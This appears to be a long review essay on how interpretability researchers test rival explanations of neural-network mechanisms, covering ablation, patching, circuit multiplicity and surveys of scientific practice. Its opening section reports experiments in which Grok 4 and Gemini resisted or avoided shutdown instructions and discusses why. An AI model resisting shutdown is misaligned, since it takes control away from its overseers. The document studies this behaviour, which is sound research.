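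Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after one clarification. When Palisade told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", the rate fell to 2%. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than its own prompts. The wording clearly matters a lot, but the team did not test its prompts on Grok 4, so it is unclear whether they would have eliminated the remaining 2%.

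Critics' main objection is that Gemini may have resisted shutdown in order to finish its task, until a clear order outweighed that goal. A model can have this reason to stay switched on even if survival is not a goal in itself. The table shows what this explanation and three others predict.

| Explanation | Unclear priorities | Shutdown has clear priority | Clear priority, and the model will be wiped | Shutdown after the task |
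|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model values survival more than instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| The model values survival, but less than clear instructions | May resist | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| The model stays on in order to finish the task | May resist | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| The model is unsure which instruction has priority | May resist | Complies | Complies | Complies |

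The experiments refute only the first explanation for these models in this setting, and the other three all fit the results. Google DeepMind's team accepted that a mild preference for survival was possible, and one of its members agreed in discussion that the model may have resisted to finish its task. The remaining dispute was mostly about how worrying that is. A Palisade researcher likewise attributed much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks, and said that Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive.

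A better test for a weak preference for survival would be to threaten the model while its instructions are still unclear. Google DeepMind's team added the threat only after clarifying the instructions, when compliance had already reached 100%. With the unclear instructions, compliance was 84%, and a preference that clear instructions normally override could have had a visible effect on that rate.

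Gemini may also have treated the task as a game. In the original version, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it did not comply at once. In the version that told it to allow a shutdown, it did so in 89% of the remaining failures. The team classed this as confusion about the instructions, but a model that suspects a puzzle may interpret the instructions correctly and still not treat them as serious. Stating the priorities more firmly could fix either problem.

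### Exclusion, mixture and untested rivals

The four disputes ended differently, and each left at least one plausible rival that the experiments described here did not test.

| Dispute | Outcome | Untested rival |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | Exclusion: specialised induction heads do not drive few-shot accuracy in larger models | Heads that do both help mainly by copying |
| Looking up a fact | Mixture of three mechanisms | The model switches between mechanisms from prompt to prompt |
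| Rhyming | Depends on the model | The injected word sets the theme of the line |
| Resisting shutdown | Exclusion: survival does not outweigh clear instructions | Survival matters when instructions are unclear |

Both exclusions rule out a strong version of a hypothesis but not a weaker one. For learning from examples, the weaker version concerns the heads that Yin and Steinhardt chose to leave intact. One test would be to replace each of these heads' outputs with its average across prompts for the same task. This would preserve a summary of the task but remove anything the head had copied from the particular prompt. If accuracy did not fall, the summary would be enough.

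Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their combined model of looking up facts to averages over many prompts. Suppose that position determines the answer on 60% of prompts and the name determines it on the other 40%. The average would look the same as if both signals influenced every answer in those proportions. Rai and colleagues found a similar problem with circuits derived from a whole dataset. On individual prompts, switching between the signals predicts one confident answer, while blending them predicts that the model will divide its probability between two. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recorded the probabilities for each patch before averaging, so they could check this without a new experiment.

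When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, its "rabbit" feature might make the next line about rabbits without setting "rabbit" as the last word. After one injection of "rabbit", the line ended "like a timid hare", which fits a theme better than a planned word. But lines ended with the injected word 70% of the time, which favours planning, since a theme alone would not obviously put the word there so often. A count of how often the word appeared earlier in the line would make this evidence more convincing.

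Injecting the same features before ordinary prose, where the model has no rhyme to plan, would also help. In a similar experiment, Hanna and Ameisen used features from couplets to steer Qwen-3 models as they continued children's stories. The models often produced the chosen word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it. Features like these can therefore shape a sentence even when there is no rhyme to plan.

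## Why a result may not exclude a rival

In the disputes about language models, some rivals survived because nobody had run the experiments that would separate them. A rival can also survive an experiment designed to exclude it, because every prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as on the hypothesis. If the prediction fails, the fault may lie with an assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A separate problem, non-identifiability, arises when several explanations pass every test.

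### Blaming the assumption

*Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the Duhem–Quine problem with the hypothesis that water boils at 100 °C. Someone who sees water boil at 90 °C will probably check the altitude and the thermometer before giving up the hypothesis.

Del Pin and colleagues had the same problem in their own research. One theory holds that people perceive only fragments of a complex scene and use later cues to reconstruct the rest. If so, people who glimpsed a red car should be more accurate when the cue is the original picture than when it is the word "car", which has less detail. Accuracy was about the same with both cues. The researchers regard this as a difficulty for the theory but not a refutation, because they had never shown that words help less with reconstruction, their experiment may have been too coarse to detect a difference,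 and the result might not hold in other laboratories.

How much a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis depends on how secure the assumption is. Let a be the probability that the assumption is true. Suppose the prediction fails equally often whether the hypothesis, the assumption or both are false, and never fails if both are true. Then

odds on the hypothesis after the failure = odds before × (1 − a)

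If the hypothesis starts at a probability of 50% and the assumption is 99% certain, a failed prediction lowers the hypothesis's probability to 1%. If the assumption is only 80% certain, the probability falls only to 17%.

### Ablations outside the normal range

Ablating a component can hurt performance by removing the information it carried or by giving later layers values that they never normally receive. Researchers usually assume the first cause. Suppose a head's output in one direction is 8 when a name repeats and 12 when none does. Setting this output to zero removes the information about repetition, but it also removes a constant of about 10 that later layers have always received, so either loss could explain a collapse in performance.

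Replacing the head's output with its average, 10, keeps the constant, but the head never outputs 10 either. Copying the output from another prompt gives 8 or 12, both normal values, but the copied value may still conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the original prompt.

The choice of replacement values can greatly change the resulting circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran an automated search called ACDC on the Mary and John task. ACDC removes connections one by one if ablating them hardly changes the output. When the replacement values came from another prompt, the circuits averaged 353 connections and chose the right name 91% of the time. With zeros and the same threshold for removal, they averaged 2,195 connections and chose the right name 87.5% of the time. Some of the extra connections may carry relevant information, but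 the search may have kept others only because setting them to zero disrupts later layers.

### Components that compensate

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is if other parts compensate, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

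For each layer, the researchers compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect should be at least as large, since ablation also removes the layer's output from the input to later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

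When a layer was ablated, later layers made up for part of the drop in the top answer's logit. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more. The late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, restoring about 70% of the drop. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

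Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. But Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. The cause of compensation is unclear.

At least three explanations are possible when an ablation has no effect. McGrath and colleagues describe simple models of two of them, cancellation and takeover. Researchers can distinguish all three by measuring the ablated component's direct effect and watching how later components respond.

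| Why the output did not change | Component's direct effect | Later components after the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The component is irrelevant | None | Do not change |
| Later components normally cancel its output | Present | Stop cancelling |
| Other components take over its work | Present | Contribute more |

Ablating several parts together can also reveal what single ablations miss. Chen and colleagues studied three connections in GPT-2 that form a chain from the input, through the first MLP and head 10.7, to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy on the Mary and John task at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the names. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. Why the second removal lowers accuracy so much is puzzling, since the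 first already breaks the chain.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Activation patching can mislead in the opposite way, by producing the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Researchers often patch only the direction in a layer's activations that they think represents the property of interest. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use that direction.

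A small invented network shows how. Its output is a + 2z, and it also computes a number x that nothing later reads.

| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 |
| x | 1 | −1 |
| z | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | −1 |

The network transmits the property through a. Suppose a researcher believes that x + z represents the property. To test this, the researcher takes a run with the property present and replaces x + z with its value from a run without the property, leaving x − z unchanged. The sum x + z changes from 1 to −1 and x − z stays at 1, so x becomes 0 and z becomes −1. The output is now 1 − 2 = −1, as it would be if the property were absent.

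Patching x alone would have no effect because no later computation uses it, and patching z alone would have no effect because z is 0 in both runs. The combined patch works only because it turns a difference in x into a value of z that never normally occurs. Makelov and colleagues call the route through z a dormant pathway. The risk is greatest when researchers use an automated search for whichever direction produces the predicted outputs, since nothing in the search rules out such routes.

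Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, and show that the definition also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to accept. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated their patches.

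Méloux and colleagues report another argument, that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the network. They think that stating the purpose of the explanation resolves the debate, but it resolves only part of it. Someone who only wants to change the output can use a dormant pathway, but someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its output cannot. Stating the purpose also doesn't establish whether the illusions are common in practice. Makelov and colleagues accept that patching a direction can be valid if there is further evidence. In the invented network, the researcher could get this evidence by checking whether the patch gives z a value outside its normal range.

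### Experiments that rest on different assumptions

Several experiments together can make a hypothesis very improbable, even though the Duhem–Quine problem prevents them from excluding it with certainty. Suppose three predictions fail, each relying on a different assumption that is 80% certain. If the assumptions are independent, the odds on the hypothesis are multiplied by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so a probability that started at 50% falls below 1%. If all three predictions rely on the same assumption, one false assumption could explain all three failures, so the odds are multiplied by 0.2 and the probability falls only to 17%.

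Jacopin's two experiments on Gemma 2 2B came close to this. Neither changed the rhymes much, and only one depended on choosing the right features to inject. But both left the original rhyme word in the prompt, so they share the assumption that the model could not recover the rhyme from that word. If it could, compensation could have hidden a plan at the line break both times.

Researchers can also check an assumption separately, for example by testing a thermometer in melting ice. A positive control, such as running a test on networks with known mechanisms, checks the whole procedure.

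### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Better controls do not help much if several explanations make the same correct predictions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

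They ran every possible circuit in this network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they searched for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if every value above 0.3 counts as "on", but AND if only values above 0.9 do. Both interpretations are consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

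Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. XOR has many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways of matching them to the network's activations with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

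These counts probably exaggerate the number of rival mechanisms. A neuron with activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2 encodes how many inputs are 1, and "OR" and "AND" each describe only part of this. The matrix and coset accounts of card-shuffling networks were likewise partial descriptions of the same neurons. The consistency test does not require examining the next layer's weights, but a researcher could do so to see whether the difference between 0.6 and 1.2 affects the output.

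The 85 circuits raise a more serious doubt about the tests. A circuit counts as perfect if it gives the right answers when the rest of the network is removed. This shows that the circuit can produce those answers alone, but not that the full network relies on it.

### A mapping that fits any algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In the simplest case, a variable corresponds to certain neurons. More generally, the researcher uses a function to turn a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, replaces some entries with those from another run, and converts the list back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which in practice means rotating or reflecting the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen without this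 restriction.

They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, if four further conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
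- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The proof depends on how much freedom the function has. After a swap, part of the list comes from one input and part from another. No single input normally produces that combination, so the function can convert it back into any activations, including ones that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Because every input produces distinct activations, the function can do this for every pair of inputs, much like a lookup table. The algorithm's predictions then come true, but the function performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

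The proof guarantees only that such a function exists, not that anyone could learn it from data or that it would work on new inputs. So Sutter and colleagues also trained functions of different complexity and tested them on new examples. For the indirect object task, their algorithm had one variable, the order of the names, which determines which name to output. With a complex function, the algorithm fitted a language model with 410 million parameters almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before training began. It also fitted smaller models that never learned the task. Linear functions gave a near-perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

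In another experiment, one algorithm stayed at around 50% even with a complex function. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the function being too small. So some algorithms can still fail in practice, although they might succeed with a larger function.

Allowing only linear functions prevents the lookup-table trick. Sutter and colleagues found that linear fits improved as the model learned the task, which suggests that the restriction also makes the test more informative. But some networks encode information nonlinearly, so a network may implement an algorithm even if that algorithm fails the linear test. The restriction therefore reduces non-identifiability but makes the Duhem–Quine problem worse, because it adds linearity as another auxiliary assumption.

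Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the function should be. Researchers can report how well each rival algorithm fits both the trained network and an untrained one at several levels of complexity, instead of choosing a single limit. An algorithm that needs a complex function only for the untrained network has much better support than one that needs a complex function for both.

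### Do many circuits mean many mechanisms?

Two 2026 papers, both co-authored by Jingcheng Niu, report searches for multiple circuits in language models and seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that a single task has many distinct mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues) argues that circuits can look different while performing the same computation.

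Chen and colleagues searched for a small set of connections that can perform the Mary and John task with everything else set to zero. After finding one such circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but they shared only 96 connections. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

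Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why many circuits exist. If thousands of connections each add a little to the answer, many different subsets will add up to nearly the same total. But the circuits need not be separate mechanisms. They may be samples of one computation that the network spreads over many connections, just as different random samples of voters can predict the same winner because they come from the same electorate.

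Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in computation. They used a copying task in which a model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, and extracted 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

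The circuits differed between bands, but circuits from repeated searches on the same band differed almost as much. The researchers tested whether the differences mattered by adding the connections found in only one band's circuits to a core shared by all. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred.

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the trained networks, and the team ran its tests on those six.

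| Conditions compared | Overlap between circuits, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words (largest model) | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |
| Copying and memorised answers | 78.9% | 21.1% | −6% |

The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist, at least in small networks. Copying a model's activations on common words into its runs on rare words, or the reverse, gave further evidence that the bands share a mechanism. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

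The benefit was slightly greater, by 0.016 to 0.029, on the band that a connection came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their original ablation method, which used values from other prompts, probably caused this difference, rather than a small degree of specialisation. The difference was not significant when they ablated with zeros or averages instead. This evidence is weak in the larger models, because setting connections to zero reduced accuracy almost to chance and left little room for a difference to appear.

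The two papers agree that one search does not find *the* circuit for a task. Both also find that the circuits share some structure. With only the 11 connections common to all 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. In all but the smallest of Bayat Makou and colleagues' models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance.

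Chen and colleagues reply that even a common core is not essential. When they excluded three of its connections, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could find one for each order of the names. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the prompts always put the right name first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name without detecting which name repeats. Testing each circuit on the other order would show whether it does this.

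So the findings do not conflict, but the conclusions do if "mechanism" means the same thing in both. Chen and colleagues count different sets of connections as different mechanisms. Under the definition used here for rival hypotheses, two sets are different mechanisms only if they perform different computations. Low overlap and equal accuracy do not show whether they do. A better test would run the circuits on sentences for which the possible algorithms give different answers, such as those in which both names repeat, and check whether the circuits' answers differ.

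A model may still use several mechanisms for some tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Dutta and colleagues that several pathways in Llama-2 7B produce the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. A researcher could therefore separate the pathways by changing one part of the text at a time.

### When two explanations are the same

To count rival explanations, researchers need to know when two descriptions give the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, descriptions that differ only in wording or labels are not rivals. A vague interpretation, such as "it computes the answer somehow", has far more implementations than a detailed one,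 so the two are not equivalent even if both are true of the same network.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing networks. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. Averaging over many variants gives a score:

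congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|

where p and q are how often the first and second network are closer to their own variants. If both are one half, congruity is 1. If both are 1, it is 0.

They checked the score on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score can therefore also show that two algorithms are partly alike.

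On the Mary and John task, the scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

The method would be useful for deciding whether Chen and colleagues' circuits perform different computations, but it is hard to apply to them. To make variants, Sun and Toneva have to know which components lie outside the circuit. If a network contains several circuits for the task, altering everything outside one may damage the others. The method also compares activations through linear functions, so it may miss a shared algorithm that two networks encode in different nonlinear ways. A high score shows that two networks work alike, but not how they work.

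### Choosing among explanations that pass

Researchers could also choose between explanations using criteria such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that researchers should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

The simplest explanation can also be wrong. By itself, the chain of three connections through head 10.7 gives the right name 86.7% of the time. No connections feed the head's queries or keys, so it attends equally to every word. Since this head lowers the scores of names it attends to, it probably lowers John's more than Mary's only because John occurs twice. This explanation is much simpler than one with 26 heads, but it predicts no clear difference between the scores when both names occur twice. GPT-2 small still scores Mary higher in such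 sentences. Simplicity is therefore better treated as a reason to give an explanation a higher starting probability, which later results can outweigh.

Explaining a result that an account was not designed to explain, as the ρ-set account of card-shuffling networks did, is a virtue closer to evidence. A false account would have been less likely to succeed, so this raises the account's probability in a way that simplicity does not. Méloux and colleagues also suggest demanding more of each explanation, for example that it justify omitting parts of the network. Requiring circuits to match more of the model's output can also limit how much they differ. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method, two circuits for the Mary and John task could overlap by as little as 6% if they only had to choose the right name. The lowest overlap was 34% if they had to match the model's probabilities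 for every possible next token.

Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they always make the same predictions. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Rival accounts of a network rarely agree on every prediction. A second "Mary" in the sentence was enough to distinguish the two accounts of head 7.9. Researchers should therefore look for an input or intervention on which the explanations differ before accepting several of them.

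How much an unexcluded rival matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a company wants to use the invented "truth direction" to detect when a language model writes something it represents as false. The company can leave open which of several circuits computes the direction, as long as the direction stays reliable on the texts the company will check. But it needs an experiment to determine whether the direction represents truth or what most people would accept, because in the second case the detector would fail on popular misconceptions.

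## Why most studies still test one hypothesis

Hidden assumptions and non-identifiability complicate comparisons between explanations, but many studies consider only one explanation. Ecologists have measured how common this is in their field. The evidence about interpretability studies is less direct.

### What surveys have counted

Betini, Avgar and Fryxell (2017), in *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, examined 100 papers from five leading journals, spread evenly over 2001 to 2011. They left out reviews and purely theoretical or methodological papers. They report in the abstract that 21 of the 100 tested more than one hypothesis, but their detailed counts add up to 22.

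| Hypotheses tested | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| One, with no possible alternative except "no effect" | 12 |
| One, although alternatives were possible | 39 |
| Two | 14 |
| More than two | 8 |

Platt's method of elimination requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, and only four of the 22 papers tested them. In the other 18, several hypotheses could be true together, so those papers were closer to Chamberlin's approach of asking how much each cause contributes.

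*When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* (Betts, Hadley and colleagues, 2021) reported an even lower rate. Of 268 articles published between 1991 and 2015, 6.7% considered several explanations for the same phenomenon. The readers who classified the articles spent at most ten minutes on each abstract and introduction, so they would have missed alternatives that came up later. Betts and colleagues also had two rival hypotheses about the trend. Scientists might state hypotheses less often than they used to, because large datasets and machine learning make it easy to describe patterns without explaining them, or more often, because journals and funders now ask for them. The study found no significant change, but both pressures may be real and cancel out.

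Two 2026 surveys of interpretability measured related habits, but neither counted rival hypotheses. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and similar methods. None contained what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, though three had a partial substitute, a sensitivity analysis of their conclusions. Eight supported a causal claim at least partly with a score such as faithfulness, without separately stating the assumptions that would justify this.

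Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them all. The coding also seems strict. The coder marked *Interpretability in the Wild* as having no falsifiability test, although Wang and colleagues' experiment that reversed the position signal could easily have contradicted their account. The audit may measure how often researchers test the assumptions behind a claim, rather than how often they test the claim itself.

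An extension to 30 papers used two coders, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers had a section on its assumptions. The coders couldn't have told this from an abstract, so the result adds almost nothing to the evidence from the original ten.

The larger survey, from a separate paper also titled *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), covers 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% formally defined their goal. The researchers checked 25 of the answers and agreed with 88% of them, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere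 from about 70% to 96%. Only 19% of the papers concerned mechanistic interpretability, so the figures mostly describe neighbouring research.

Even so, the 77% suggests that rival mechanisms are rare partly because researchers who introduce a method usually want to show that it beats other methods. Their papers therefore compare methods rather than explanations of a network.

The claim that most interpretability studies test one hypothesis is inferred from ecology and from individual disputes, not measured. Measuring it would be fairly easy. Someone could take a random sample of papers and record whether each one states a second mechanism for the behaviour, and whether the two mechanisms predict different results for any of its experiments.

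### A claim can be falsifiable and still have no rival

Criticism of the field has mostly concerned falsifiability. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after they randomised the network's weights. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they had looked convincing because people pay attention to edges too. A researcher who had listed "the map shows the edges in the picture" as a rival hypothesis would have had a reason to run this check.

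Leavitt and Morcos also show how to improve a hypothesis in stages, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how the network functions | Nothing could refute it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | They could exist without being important |
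| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy | It has no rival |
| Strong | Ablating a curve neuron should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. But if the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, ablating such a direction should do more damage | The comparison may favour directions |

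The average version is already falsifiable, but only the strong version specifies an alternative hypothesis and how the results would differ if it were true. Its weakness is that there are far more directions than neurons, so a search for the most selective direction will probably find one more selective than any neuron, whether the network relies on neurons or directions. A fairer test would rotate the axes at random and compare the neurons with an equal number of directions along the new axes.

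Much research on circuits has reached the average level. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that causal and mechanistic studies come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work did. They call the hypotheses in these studies weakly to moderately falsifiable. They also point out that several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Hypotheses tested one at a time will not solve that problem, even if the tests improve.

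### Looking where the hypothesis predicts success

People who test a hypothesis tend to try cases where they expect it to hold. In Wason's original number task, the rule was "any three numbers in rising order". Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times, and announce the wrong rule.

Many psychologists took this habit for a bias towards confirmation. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that it is often a sensible way to find errors. Suppose that a hypothesis covers a share p of all possible cases, that the true rule covers an equal share, and that a share s of the hypothesis's cases also fit the true rule. A positive test tries a case that the hypothesis covers, and a negative test tries one that it doesn't. Then

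chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis = 1 − s

chance that a negative test refutes it = p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − p)

If a hypothesis and the true rule each cover 1% of cases, and half of the cases that fit the hypothesis also fit the rule, then testing a case that fits the hypothesis (a positive test) exposes the error 50% of the time. Testing a case that doesn't fit it (a negative test) exposes the error about 0.5% of the time. In Wason's task, the hypothesis is that the numbers rise by two and the true rule is that they rise. Positive tests cannot expose the error there, because every sequence that rises by two also rises.

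A similar error can occur in interpretability. Suppose a researcher thinks that a feature responds to rabbits, when it actually responds to any small furry animal. Every text about rabbits will activate it, and most other texts won't, because few of them mention small furry animals. But unlike Wason's participants, the researcher can expose the error without a rival hypothesis, by collecting a random sample of the texts that activate the feature and counting how many have nothing to do with rabbits.

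None of these tests would have helped with head 7.9 on the original templates, where every sentence fits both accounts. Distinguishing the accounts requires a new kind of sentence, and a researcher without a second hypothesis has little to indicate which kind to write. Rival hypotheses are therefore most valuable when the properties in question always occur together in the available data.

In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described both confirming hypotheses and trying to refute them. Sometimes Nanda forms a guess, thinks of experiments that should succeed if it is true, and "repeatedly" tries to confirm it. When experiments have gone so well that wishful thinking becomes a worry, Nanda tries to break the hypothesis instead, which Nanda calls red-teaming. Nanda's most productive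 approach, however, has been to plot things and follow up whatever looks interesting.

Red-teaming is close to Platt's private test of asking what could disprove a theory, but it still starts from one hypothesis. In the same interview, Nanda advises having several. Nanda says a researcher who can think of four explanations in five minutes is in a much stronger position than one who thinks of none, and should expect the favourites to be wrong. Nanda also says that without any idea of what is going on, "it's hard to notice what's surprising".

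The interview also shows the limits of testing only one explanation, however thoroughly. When Nanda was asked for examples of algorithms inside networks, he was most confident in the account of modular addition now called Clock. Other researchers have since disputed that account by comparing it with a specific alternative.

Chamberlin blamed attachment to a first idea, which he called "parental affection". Betini and colleagues cite a study in which Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists over more than three years of Apollo moon missions. The scientists had published conflicting views of what the missions would find. Those whom their colleagues considered most attached to their theories did not change their minds, despite overwhelming contrary evidence. This supports Chamberlin's description of committed theorists but is weaker evidence about other scientists.

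### What scores and journals reward

Interpretability researchers are also rewarded for finding one good circuit. An automated search can return a circuit with a faithfulness score of 90%, which is easy to compare with the 85% from an earlier method. Ruling out a rival explanation of the same components doesn't change the score, so a team that spends a month testing which of two mechanisms a circuit uses won't improve its ranking on a benchmark that ranks methods by faithfulness.

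Users of these methods don't seem to demand such comparisons either. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About half chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, but it suggests a method can spread without strong evidence that its explanations are right.

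Journals may discourage multiple hypotheses too. Betini and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a paper with one hypothesis is easier to write and review, and that one with several can look confused. Betts and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, finding that articles that stated hypotheses were not cited more than other articles and were no more likely to have major grants behind them. Stating hypotheses therefore seems to bring no personal reward, but the results show no sign of a penalty.

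Lan and colleagues call checking other people's explanations "cleaning work" and say that it brings little prestige, particularly when it concerns a small part of a paper. The dispute over card shuffles fits this pattern, since each of the three accounts appeared as a new explanation in a separate paper. Comparing two of them in the first paper might not have earned anyone another publication.

### The cost of a second hypothesis

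In ecology, testing a second hypothesis can make an experiment too large to be practical. Betini and colleagues describe an experiment by Henry Wilbur on how species in ponds affect one another. Wilbur compared 16 combinations of species, each in four tanks, for 64 tanks in total. All species started at the same density. Testing whether starting density mattered, with three densities for each of four species, would have required 81 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and 324 tanks.

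Interpretability researchers rarely face costs like these. They can reuse the same network for every experiment, and testing a second hypothesis may need no extra runs. Nainani and colleagues had already recorded where head 7.9 attends when both names repeat, so to compare two accounts of the head, someone would only have had to write down what each predicts. The main constraint is the researcher's time, because thinking of a serious rival hypothesis, building prompts for which the two hypotheses predict different results, and checking the auxiliary assumptions can take much longer than running the code.

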